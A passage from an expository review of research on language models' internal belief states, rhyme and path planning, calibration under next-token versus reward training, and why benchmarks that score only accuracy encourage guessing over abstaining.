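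The moves of an Othello game determine the board completely, so a model can track the board without representing any uncertainty. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, chose a task where uncertainty is unavoidable. They trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov processes, which move at random among a few states that an observer can't see. At each step, the process emits a visible symbol, with probabilities that depend on the hidden state.

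The main example has three hidden states, so the belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1 and corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for complete ignorance. Every new symbol moves the point, just as the word "long" changed the belief about the film critic's opinion. The points for all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

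Shai and colleagues recorded the transformer's activations at every position and looked for a two-dimensional projection that would place each activation at the correct belief point. The projection they found closely reproduced the fractal, and closer matches went with lower prediction loss.

This match might show only that the network represents its next-symbol forecast, because with three states and three symbols, one can calculate the belief state from that forecast. A different process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ, and repeats. An observer who knows where each group of three begins will forecast the second bit at 50/50 whether the first was 0 or 1, but needs the first bit to predict the third. The transformer's activations distinguished states like these, which have the same next-symbol forecast, although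 the information was spread over several layers.

This is the most direct evidence that next-token training can produce a graded representation of uncertainty about a hidden cause. However, the networks were tiny, and their training data came from sources with a short, fixed list of hidden states, which human writing doesn't have. Recovering information with a projection also doesn't establish that the network uses that information.

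### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers can use rhyming poetry to look for planning in ordinary language models, because the end of a line has to rhyme with the line before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to write most of the line before choosing a word that fitted both the sense and the rhyme.

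To trace the computation, the researchers trained a replacement model that approximates much of Claude's processing with 30 million features. A feature is a component that becomes active for something recognisable, such as a particular word or sound. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the sound of "it" had activated rhyme features, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" as candidate endings.

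The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude itself. "Habit" became a much more common ending, and the words before it changed to suit it. When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, Claude followed a first line about clouds and rain with "And all the world is wet and green." Across 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" produced the intended ending 70% of the time. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. So the ending influenced the words before it, although Claude had not yet written it.

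Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed these features in the other poems, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan. They report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Because the model had gone through post-training, the experiment can't show whether next-token training alone produces such planning.

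Open models let researchers compare base models with the assistants built from them. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including the base and assistant versions of nearly every model. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated the difference between the two rhymes' average activations at the end of a line, and added 1.5 times this difference at a single token. Without steering, Google's Gemma 2 followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

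To test whether the middle of a line prepared for its ending, researchers removed the first line and the final word, then had each model supply the missing word. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line, which had set that rhyme. When a line had been steered toward a new rhyme, the models returned to the new rhyme about as reliably. In a similar test with questions, steering at the question mark changed the noun in the answer and the article before it, from "an" to "a". Assistants generally scored higher than base models, but base models planned too, so next-token training alone can produce at least this much planning.

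These results are limited evidence that the models store plans. Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. If the model attends to that word while writing the second line, changing the word's representation will change the rhyme even if the model has stored no plan. Steering at the line break also had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Lines that end in "light" may also tend to have different subjects from lines that end in "brick", so the steering vector could change the topic as well as the rhyme.

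*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if an internal representation causes it both to produce a later word and to choose earlier words that lead to it. After "The capital of Texas", a representation of Austin may already be active, but this wouldn't count as planning because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

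Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Of Alibaba's Qwen3 models that they tested, the smallest always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Features for words such as "accountant" were active before the model produced the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold where the model had failed made it more likely. This is real planning, but only one word ahead. On 985 rhyming couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it early, but there was little sign that the intended word shaped the words before it. Maar and colleagues disagree, which may be partly because they tested for the influence of a rhyming sound, which is easier to detect than a plan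 for one particular word.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) later tried to reproduce the Claude result in much smaller open models, but found no sign of a rhyme plan at the line break in 8,640 generated lines. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models, so planning a whole line ahead may appear only above a certain size. The smaller models may also plan in a way that the method can't detect. On the current evidence, many language models prepare for a word they are about to write, and a few large ones choose the end of a line before beginning it.

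### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Johannes Kepler could predict the motion of the planets with ellipses, but Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and could be used to answer other questions about moving bodies. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions of the sun and planets as tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token. On new solar systems, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

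They then trained the network further to output the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor, although a network that already represented masses and distances should have learned this easily. A program that searched for the formula that best described the network's outputs found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and left out distance altogether. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

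The test was harsh in one respect, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, and next-token loss does little to train a network to represent that mass. The mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration, so the planet's positions reveal very little about it. But this can't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas omitted distance, which the positions do reveal.

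Vafa and colleagues also ran a more general test on Othello. They trained networks on many small, invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, then checked how the networks extended each task to new games. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two games that have reached the same position, and should often give different answers for different positions. A perfect score on either measure is 1. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

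So learning to predict moves had made the network worse at distinguishing boards. It tended to group boards that allowed the same legal moves. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a model to output the whole board. The model often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

This result and the earlier Othello experiments can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A probe is trained on many labelled boards to extract the disc colours from wherever they are in the activations. A network learning a new task from a few examples will probably rely on whatever is most prominent in its activations, and after next-token training that seems to be the set of legal next moves. The Othello model therefore uses information about the board to predict moves, but cannot apply that information to every question. Similarly, information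 about what a user might mean could help a model predict text but have no effect on a new decision, such as whether to ask a question.

### A first step that training left to chance

The orbit model predicted well, but in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, next-token training didn't produce a good predictor. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives an example in which twelve arms lead away from node 29, the goal is node 2, and the correct answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2.

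Once teacher forcing has supplied 12, the model can use the shortcut to find 6 and 59 with one lookup each. To predict 12 itself, the model has to work backwards from the goal: 59 leads to 2, 6 leads to 59, and 12 leads to 6.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that their models chose the first node at random. The models were right about half the time with two arms and about a fifth of the time with five. This was true even of a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, and even after the models had fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly. To confirm that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node. The models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

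Because of the shortcut, the models could learn the right choice only from the loss on the first node. But working backwards takes several lookups, and one mistake makes the final answer useless, so getting most of the lookups right doesn't lower the loss. If there are ten possible operations at each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations works.

On graphs with five arms, the path-finding models were right only 20% of the time, and their mistakes came at the first choice. This doesn't fit the argument, made by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and others, that small errors compound over a long answer. With a 1% chance of error per token, a five-token answer would still be right about 95% of the time.

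Many of the models solved the problem when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path in reverse, from the goal back to the centre. Each step then became a simple lookup, which even models trained from scratch could learn. The networks were therefore capable of the computation, but they didn't learn it through teacher forcing in the original order.

Later work has narrowed the original claim. Frydenlund showed that models can learn small versions of the task with ordinary teacher forcing after modest changes to the training data, such as hiding some of the answer tokens in the input, asking for paths to nodes partway along an arm, or mixing graphs of different sizes. Some of these changes leave the shortcut available, so blocking it can't be essential. Frydenlund suggests that each change helps by giving the model easier versions of the search, from which it can build up to the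 full one. None of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew.

Frydenlund also questions whether planning makes the task hard. In one experiment, models had to begin by listing the first and last node of each arm. This required them to trace every arm but not to choose between them, yet only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. The main difficulty seems to be tracing a chain of connections internally.

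In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how long a chain models can learn to trace. They asked for only the first node, so that the rest of the answer could not provide a shortcut. They counted any performance detectably above chance as success, which is a lenient standard. A tiny transformer trained from scratch succeeded on problems requiring three steps of look-ahead but failed at four. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, both trained further on the task, reached five steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached seven with only examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off. The results fit Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation of why the first node is hard to learn, which predicts that difficulty rises steeply with each extra step but not that models fail completely.

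Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, although models trained directly on eight-step problems learned nothing. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write down each step backwards from the goal solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates. The limit therefore applies mainly to discovering long computations that a model must perform without writing anything down. Many current assistants can avoid it because they write out their reasoning before they answer.

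### Training on more than the next token

Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the input with identical placeholder tokens, so that the model had to predict several tokens ahead without seeing the answer. This was usually too hard for the models to learn, even on the training examples. They did learn it on some of the easier graphs, starting with the nodes nearest the goal.

A milder method, multi-token prediction, keeps the true text as context but adds output layers that predict tokens further ahead. With k output layers, the loss at position t is

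−(1/k) × [log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ)]

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared ordinary next-token training with training to predict additional tokens, using graphs with two arms of five nodes. Next-token training never exceeded 50% accuracy, which is chance. Predicting one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million training examples.

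All of these models still wrote one token at a time, because Huang and colleagues used only the first output layer to generate the answers. So the training objective caused the failure on this task, and writing one token at a time did not prevent success.

They also tested trees that branch at every node, where the shortcut doesn't work. Next-token training then began to succeed with enough data or a large enough model, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so removing the shortcut can't be its only advantage. Huang and colleagues prove how the extra target helps a simplified two-layer transformer learn a path of three nodes. The additional output layer has to predict the goal before the model has received the middle node. This trains the first layer to attend to the goal, so the second layer can then look up which node leads to it. Next-token training mixes the learning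 signals for the two layers, which makes this solution much harder to learn.

On more realistic puzzles, the benefit varied greatly. In Countdown, the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target number. In 3-SAT, the solver must find true and false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The table gives the accuracy Huang and colleagues report.

| Tokens predicted at each position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
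|---|---|---|
| 1 (next-token training) | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

Developers of large models have also adopted multi-token training, including DeepSeek, which used a version of it for V3. But the experiments in the table used models trained for particular puzzles, so they are not evidence that the same change would make an assistant better at noticing an ambiguous request.

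Other proposals depart further from next-token training. Frydenlund trained models to rank all the remaining nodes of the correct path above every other node, with the nearest first. This worked better than the two other ways of predicting future nodes in the same experiment. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) applies diffusion language models to the path-finding task. These models begin with hidden tokens and can reveal them in any order, so they can start at the goal, where each step back is easy, and choose the arm last. Frydenlund warns against using this task to compare methods, because small changes to the data also let standard models succeed. A new design that solves the task may therefore have no advantage on natural language.

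### What a probe, an intervention and a failure can establish

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, and rhyming is a clear example. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from activations at the line break, using three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the line break than at the words that followed. The rhyme word came about eight tokens later on average. In ordinary text, similar probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from overall word frequencies, so the result didn't just reflect a general ability to predict tokens that far ahead.

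Judging by the probes alone, all three models appear to plan their rhymes at the line break. Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. While the model was writing a poem, they replaced its activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though the estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of poems. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Those two models changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line. In both, attention had probably carried the rhyme to the line break without later computations using it there.

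Interventions provide stronger evidence than probes, but they can mislead. When Lindsey and colleagues steered Claude at different tokens, the rhyme changed only when they steered at the line break, which suggested that the plan was stored there. *Planning or Improvisation?* reports that steering in small models also worked at only one position, but that this was the position where adding any vector had the most effect. A successful intervention shows that a representation can change the output, but locating a plan requires comparisons with other vectors, and measuring how often a model relies on a plan requires a broad sample of ordinary text. If an intervention at one position fails, the information may still travel by another route, as it does in Qwen and Llama.

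A behavioural failure supports the narrowest conclusion, because it applies to a particular model, training method and task. The path-finding models did fail, and probing them could not make their guesses correct. But researchers first thought this showed a general weakness in next-token training, then found that reversing the path, varying the graphs or letting the model write out its steps could fix the failure. A chatbot that guesses which meeting a user wants to move has also failed behaviourally. It may never have represented the other meeting as a possibility, or it may have done so and answered anyway, and it is impossible to tell which from its reply alone.

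## Does next-token training teach a model how uncertain to be?

When a user asks to move a meeting and could mean either of two, a model may represent both possibilities and still assign them the wrong probabilities. If it gives 95% to interpretations that are right 60% of the time, its confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask for clarification. Next-token training discourages this overconfidence because log loss penalizes it.

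### The cost of overstating a probability

A scoring rule is proper if the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. To see that log loss meets this condition, suppose that in a certain context the next word is "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" the other 30%. A model that gives "rain" a probability of q loses −log₂ q bits when the word is "rain" and −log₂(1 − q) bits when it is "snow". Its average loss is

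0.7 × (−log₂ q) + 0.3 × (−log₂(1 − q))

| Probability stated for "rain" | Loss if "rain" | Loss if "snow" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 2.00 |

Compared with predicting the true probability of 0.7 for "rain", predicting 0.99 lowers the loss by half a bit when the next word is "rain" but raises it by almost five bits when it is "snow". The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability q satisfies 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which happens only at q = 0.7.

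Some reasonable-looking scores don't encourage a model to state the true probability. Suppose there are two possible next words, one with a true probability of 0.7, and the loss is 1 minus the model's probability for the word that occurred. A model that gives the likelier word 0.7 has an average loss of 0.42, while one that gives it 1 has an average loss of only 0.3, so training would push the forecast towards certainty. Plain accuracy, the share of top guesses that are right, doesn't distinguish a forecast of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

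The loss has no separate term for calibration, but a model that misstates its probabilities has a higher expected loss. Saadat and Nemzer's assertion that the loss never explicitly rewards calibration is therefore misleading.

However, training rewards accurate probabilities for the next token in text people wrote, not for whether a whole answer is true. Because it minimises average loss over the training data, it also does not guarantee that the model will be appropriately uncertain on prompts unlike anything in that data.

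### Multiple-choice answers before and after post-training

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token (A, B, C or D), so a model's probability for that token is also its confidence in the answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), an early Anthropic study of calibration, found that base models' probabilities for these letters were often well calibrated, and more so in larger models.

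OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, in charts that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the later version was noticeably less so. Both versions had the same pretraining, so next-token prediction can't explain the loss of calibration.

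### Grouping answers by meaning

Most questions to a chatbot aren't multiple choice, and a model can phrase one answer in hundreds of ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer rather than its wording. They asked the model each question 50 times, sampling every token from the model's own probabilities. For factual questions, a second language model shortened the replies where necessary and grouped those that meant the same thing. They took the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the replies as the model's confidence.

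Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia 50 times. The wording varies, but 35 replies name Canberra, 10 name Sydney and 5 name Melbourne. The most common answer, Canberra, counts as the model's answer, and its share of the replies, 70%, counts as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. This measure doesn't test whether 20% was the right probability for Sydney.

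A loss on tokens does not obviously produce this kind of calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation begins with a miscalibrated model. On questions where its top answer has a share of 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its loss by about 0.03 bits per question if it moved probability away from every wording of the top answer until the share was 60%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

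They then assume that pretraining makes any such improvement that is easy to learn. The assumption is plausible because it doesn't require training to find the best possible model, but they have proved only weaker versions of it.

The adjustment is easy when the network can estimate how likely its reply is to end up naming Canberra. A network controls only the next token, and a reply naming Canberra might start with "The", "It's" or "Canberra". To reduce the combined share of these replies, the network must make this estimate at the first token and update it as the reply continues. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment. The estimates concern only how the network's own answers would be distributed, so the network doesn't have to identify the correct answer.

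### Three predictions and their tests

This account predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards, which replaces log loss with another objective. Step-by-step reasoning should also make calibration worse, because a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its final answer when it starts writing.

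Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The models came from several developers and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, so a small model can get many answers wrong and still accurately estimate how often it is right.

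Many of the assistants were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. To find which training stage was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example dialogues, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a third that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. In this family, then, changing the objective harmed calibration more than teaching the model to act as an assistant did.

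Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics. On school-level problems, the most common of their 50 answers was almost always right, but its share was well below 100% because the other answers were spread over many different mistakes. Assistants that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on school-level problems, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

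Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause more directly. They trained small add-ons for five base models to give the final answer immediately, with each answer appearing as often as it would in the model's full replies. When an add-on did this badly, the original model tended to be poorly calibrated. Most of these cases involved step-by-step reasoning, but one was the smallest model answering in full sentences. The test supports the explanation, although it used only one family of models and one set of problems.

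These results contradict the claim that token prediction cannot produce sensible uncertainty about answers. But that uncertainty is measured by how much 50 replies vary, and a user normally gets one. A reply naming Sydney may sound as fluent and confident as one naming Canberra. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect calibration to fail on sets of questions about popular misconceptions, where the usual answer in the training text is wrong.

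### Why rewards sharpen confidence

Training on rewards can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in some group, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the rest. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. If each right answer instead earns a reward of 1, a model that chooses A 60% of the time and B otherwise earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one that always chooses A earns 0.6. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives A a probability of 100%, even though A is right for only 60% of the questions.

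The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the tilting formula for reinforcement learning still gives A a probability of about 92%, up from 60%.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured how confidence and accuracy changed during post-training in four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published each stage. On 500 multiple-choice questions, preference training widened the gap between average confidence and accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed.

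Much of this was a change of scale, which a higher temperature can reverse. If a model gives two options 90% and 10% but is right only 75% of the time, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. After Moon fitted a temperature to each model, calibration error before and after preference training differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. AUROC differed by at most 0.016, so the models' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Moon notes that Kadavath and colleagues had likewise used a single temperature to repair the calibration of models trained on human feedback.

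The same correction helps with free-form answers. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found poor semantic calibration in three models at commonly used temperatures. Fitting the temperature on questions with known answers improved both calibration and discrimination, more reliably than methods with many more parameters did. All three models had been through post-training, so the result doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, even though Lamb and colleagues call the uncorrected models "base models".

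Post-training therefore seems to distort these probabilities more than it erases the information behind them. Correcting the distortion still requires labelled questions, and a temperature that works for one kind of question may not work for another.

### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

Good calibration doesn't stop a base model from making things up. To illustrate this, Kalai and colleagues asked the assistant DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

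Suppose a person's birthday is not in a base model's training data, but the context makes it clear that a date comes next. The calibrated forecast gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Although this forecast is as uncertain as it should be, a date sampled from it will read like a fact and be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge if one accepts only the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They set this threshold at 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and test the judge on equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. They prove that, even if the training text contains no errors,

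error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − (number of valid answers / number of wrong answers) − δ

δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's text falls above the threshold and how often real text does. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold.

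An unknown birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about every error and wrong about every valid statement, so its error rate is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the formula, at least 1 − 1/364 of the dates the model writes will be wrong, or 99.73%. The true figure is the same to two decimal places.

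Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model won't have learned. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions in a sample are of people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions will be of people who haven't appeared at all. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats capitals many times. The theorem behind this estimate needs a lot of data to be informative. With a million training examples, one of its correction terms alone lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate by 12 percentage points.

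A model could avoid all these errors by writing "I don't know", but next-token training teaches it to do this only as often as people do in similar texts. A model that never erred would therefore be miscalibrated as a predictor of text, though its confidence in its answers could still be well calibrated. For example, an assistant that declines every question about an obscure birthday predicts the text of obituaries poorly, but its low confidence in any particular date may be justified. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues regard such errors as inevitable only for base models.

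They also say that their analysis applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of text, including one that generates whole documents at once instead of predicting one word at a time. So if the theory identifies a cause in the first stage of training, that cause is the goal of imitating text from limited data.

What counts as an error in such a theory is debatable. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines truth only by what the source documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version divides statements into valid ones and errors, but it judges a reply by the prompt alone. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore doesn't cover cases where the prompt doesn't show what the user meant, such as a question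 about "phones" from someone who meant landlines.

### Tests that favour guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer, "I don't know" or a request for clarification. Under this rule, even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, and might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

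*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

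The remedy they propose is to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Someone whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

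| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With no penalty for a wrong answer, answering is always the better choice. With a penalty of 3, someone who is 60% confident should decline and someone who is 80% confident should answer. One such rule tests only whether confidence is above or below a single threshold, but a test that varied the threshold would check the whole scale. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are essentially mixtures of threshold rules like these.

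Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on four leading models from 2025. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | The same, with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
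| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduces errors, but a developer would reject it for all four models based on accuracy alone and adopt it based on scores under the stated penalty. Most of this reversal comes from having a penalty at all, since the safeguard also raised every score when the graders applied a penalty of 1 without announcing it. Announcing the penalty also helped, because the models could adapt to it. Without the safeguard, Grok 4 scored 0.02 under the hidden penalty and 0.22 under the stated one.

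The experiment shows which choices a test would reward, but it doesn't show that accuracy tests caused the models to guess, because nobody trained the same model under both kinds of grading. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so a company's release decisions don't depend only on accuracy on one test. Moon's measurements also point to a second cause, since confidence rose during training on preferences between responses, which are a different signal from benchmark scores.

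### Whether models follow a stated penalty

A stated penalty can improve a model's decisions only if the model takes the size of the penalty into account. Moon tested this by giving 12 versions of small open models Kalai and colleagues' instruction to abstain if their chance of being right is below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 would have scored higher by declining every question.

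On 500 factual questions, the models abstained 20% of the time on average under the original wording, and 91% of the time when Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with this line and by 5.5 points without it. A model that applied the rule to a fixed estimate of its chances could never abstain less as the threshold rose. The models were mainly responding to the offer of a particular reply, so the jump to 91% doesn't show that they had become cautious about what they didn't know.

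*I-CALM* (2026) puts rewards and penalties in the prompt without changing the model itself. According to Moon, its models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward for abstaining may matter more than its size.

In Moon's tests, eight more open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, responded only slightly to the threshold when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, they still gave so many wrong answers that, without the safeguard, each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

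## Can a model tell an ambiguous question from a gap in its knowledge?

Abstaining is the right response to only some kinds of doubt. Suppose a user asks an assistant "Who won the US Open?" without naming the sport or the year, and the assistant splits its probability equally between a tennis champion and a golf champion. It should ask which event the user meant. Now suppose the user asks whether the 2,506th digit of pi is odd or even, and the assistant again gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 1 bit, as before, but this question has only one meaning, so the assistant should look the digit up or admit that it doesn't know instead of asking for clarification.

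*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives a third case: "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." An assistant that assigns Royalists and Parliamentarians a probability of 0.5 each also has an entropy of 1 bit, but both answers are right, so it can give either.

The US Open question is ambiguous because it has several readings with different answers. The pi question involves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and would shrink with more training or a search. The Civil War question involves aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variation in what could follow. Researchers often count ambiguity as aleatoric too, because people who type the same words mean different things, and no amount of training on those words would reveal what a particular person meant.

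### Predicting two answers instead of one

In Chedid's example of strings of As and Bs, a forecast of 50% could mean either a fair coin or ignorance of which of two biased rules applied. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that both kinds of forecast can be calibrated, so calibration doesn't separate variation from ignorance either. If the training data has only one answer per question, we cannot in general tell how far a forecast is from the true probability without assuming something about where the answers come from.

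They collect two independent answers to each question and train the model to predict both. If answers vary, with A and B equally likely, the probability that A occurs twice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the answer is fixed but the model assigns equal probability to A and B, the probability that A occurs twice is 0.5, because the second answer always matches the first. Chedid's two rules fall in between.

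| Why the model gives A a probability of 0.5 | Probability of A twice | Probability of A after one A | Variance of the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers vary independently | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A is the answer either 80% or 20% of the time | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| One fixed answer, unknown to the model | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

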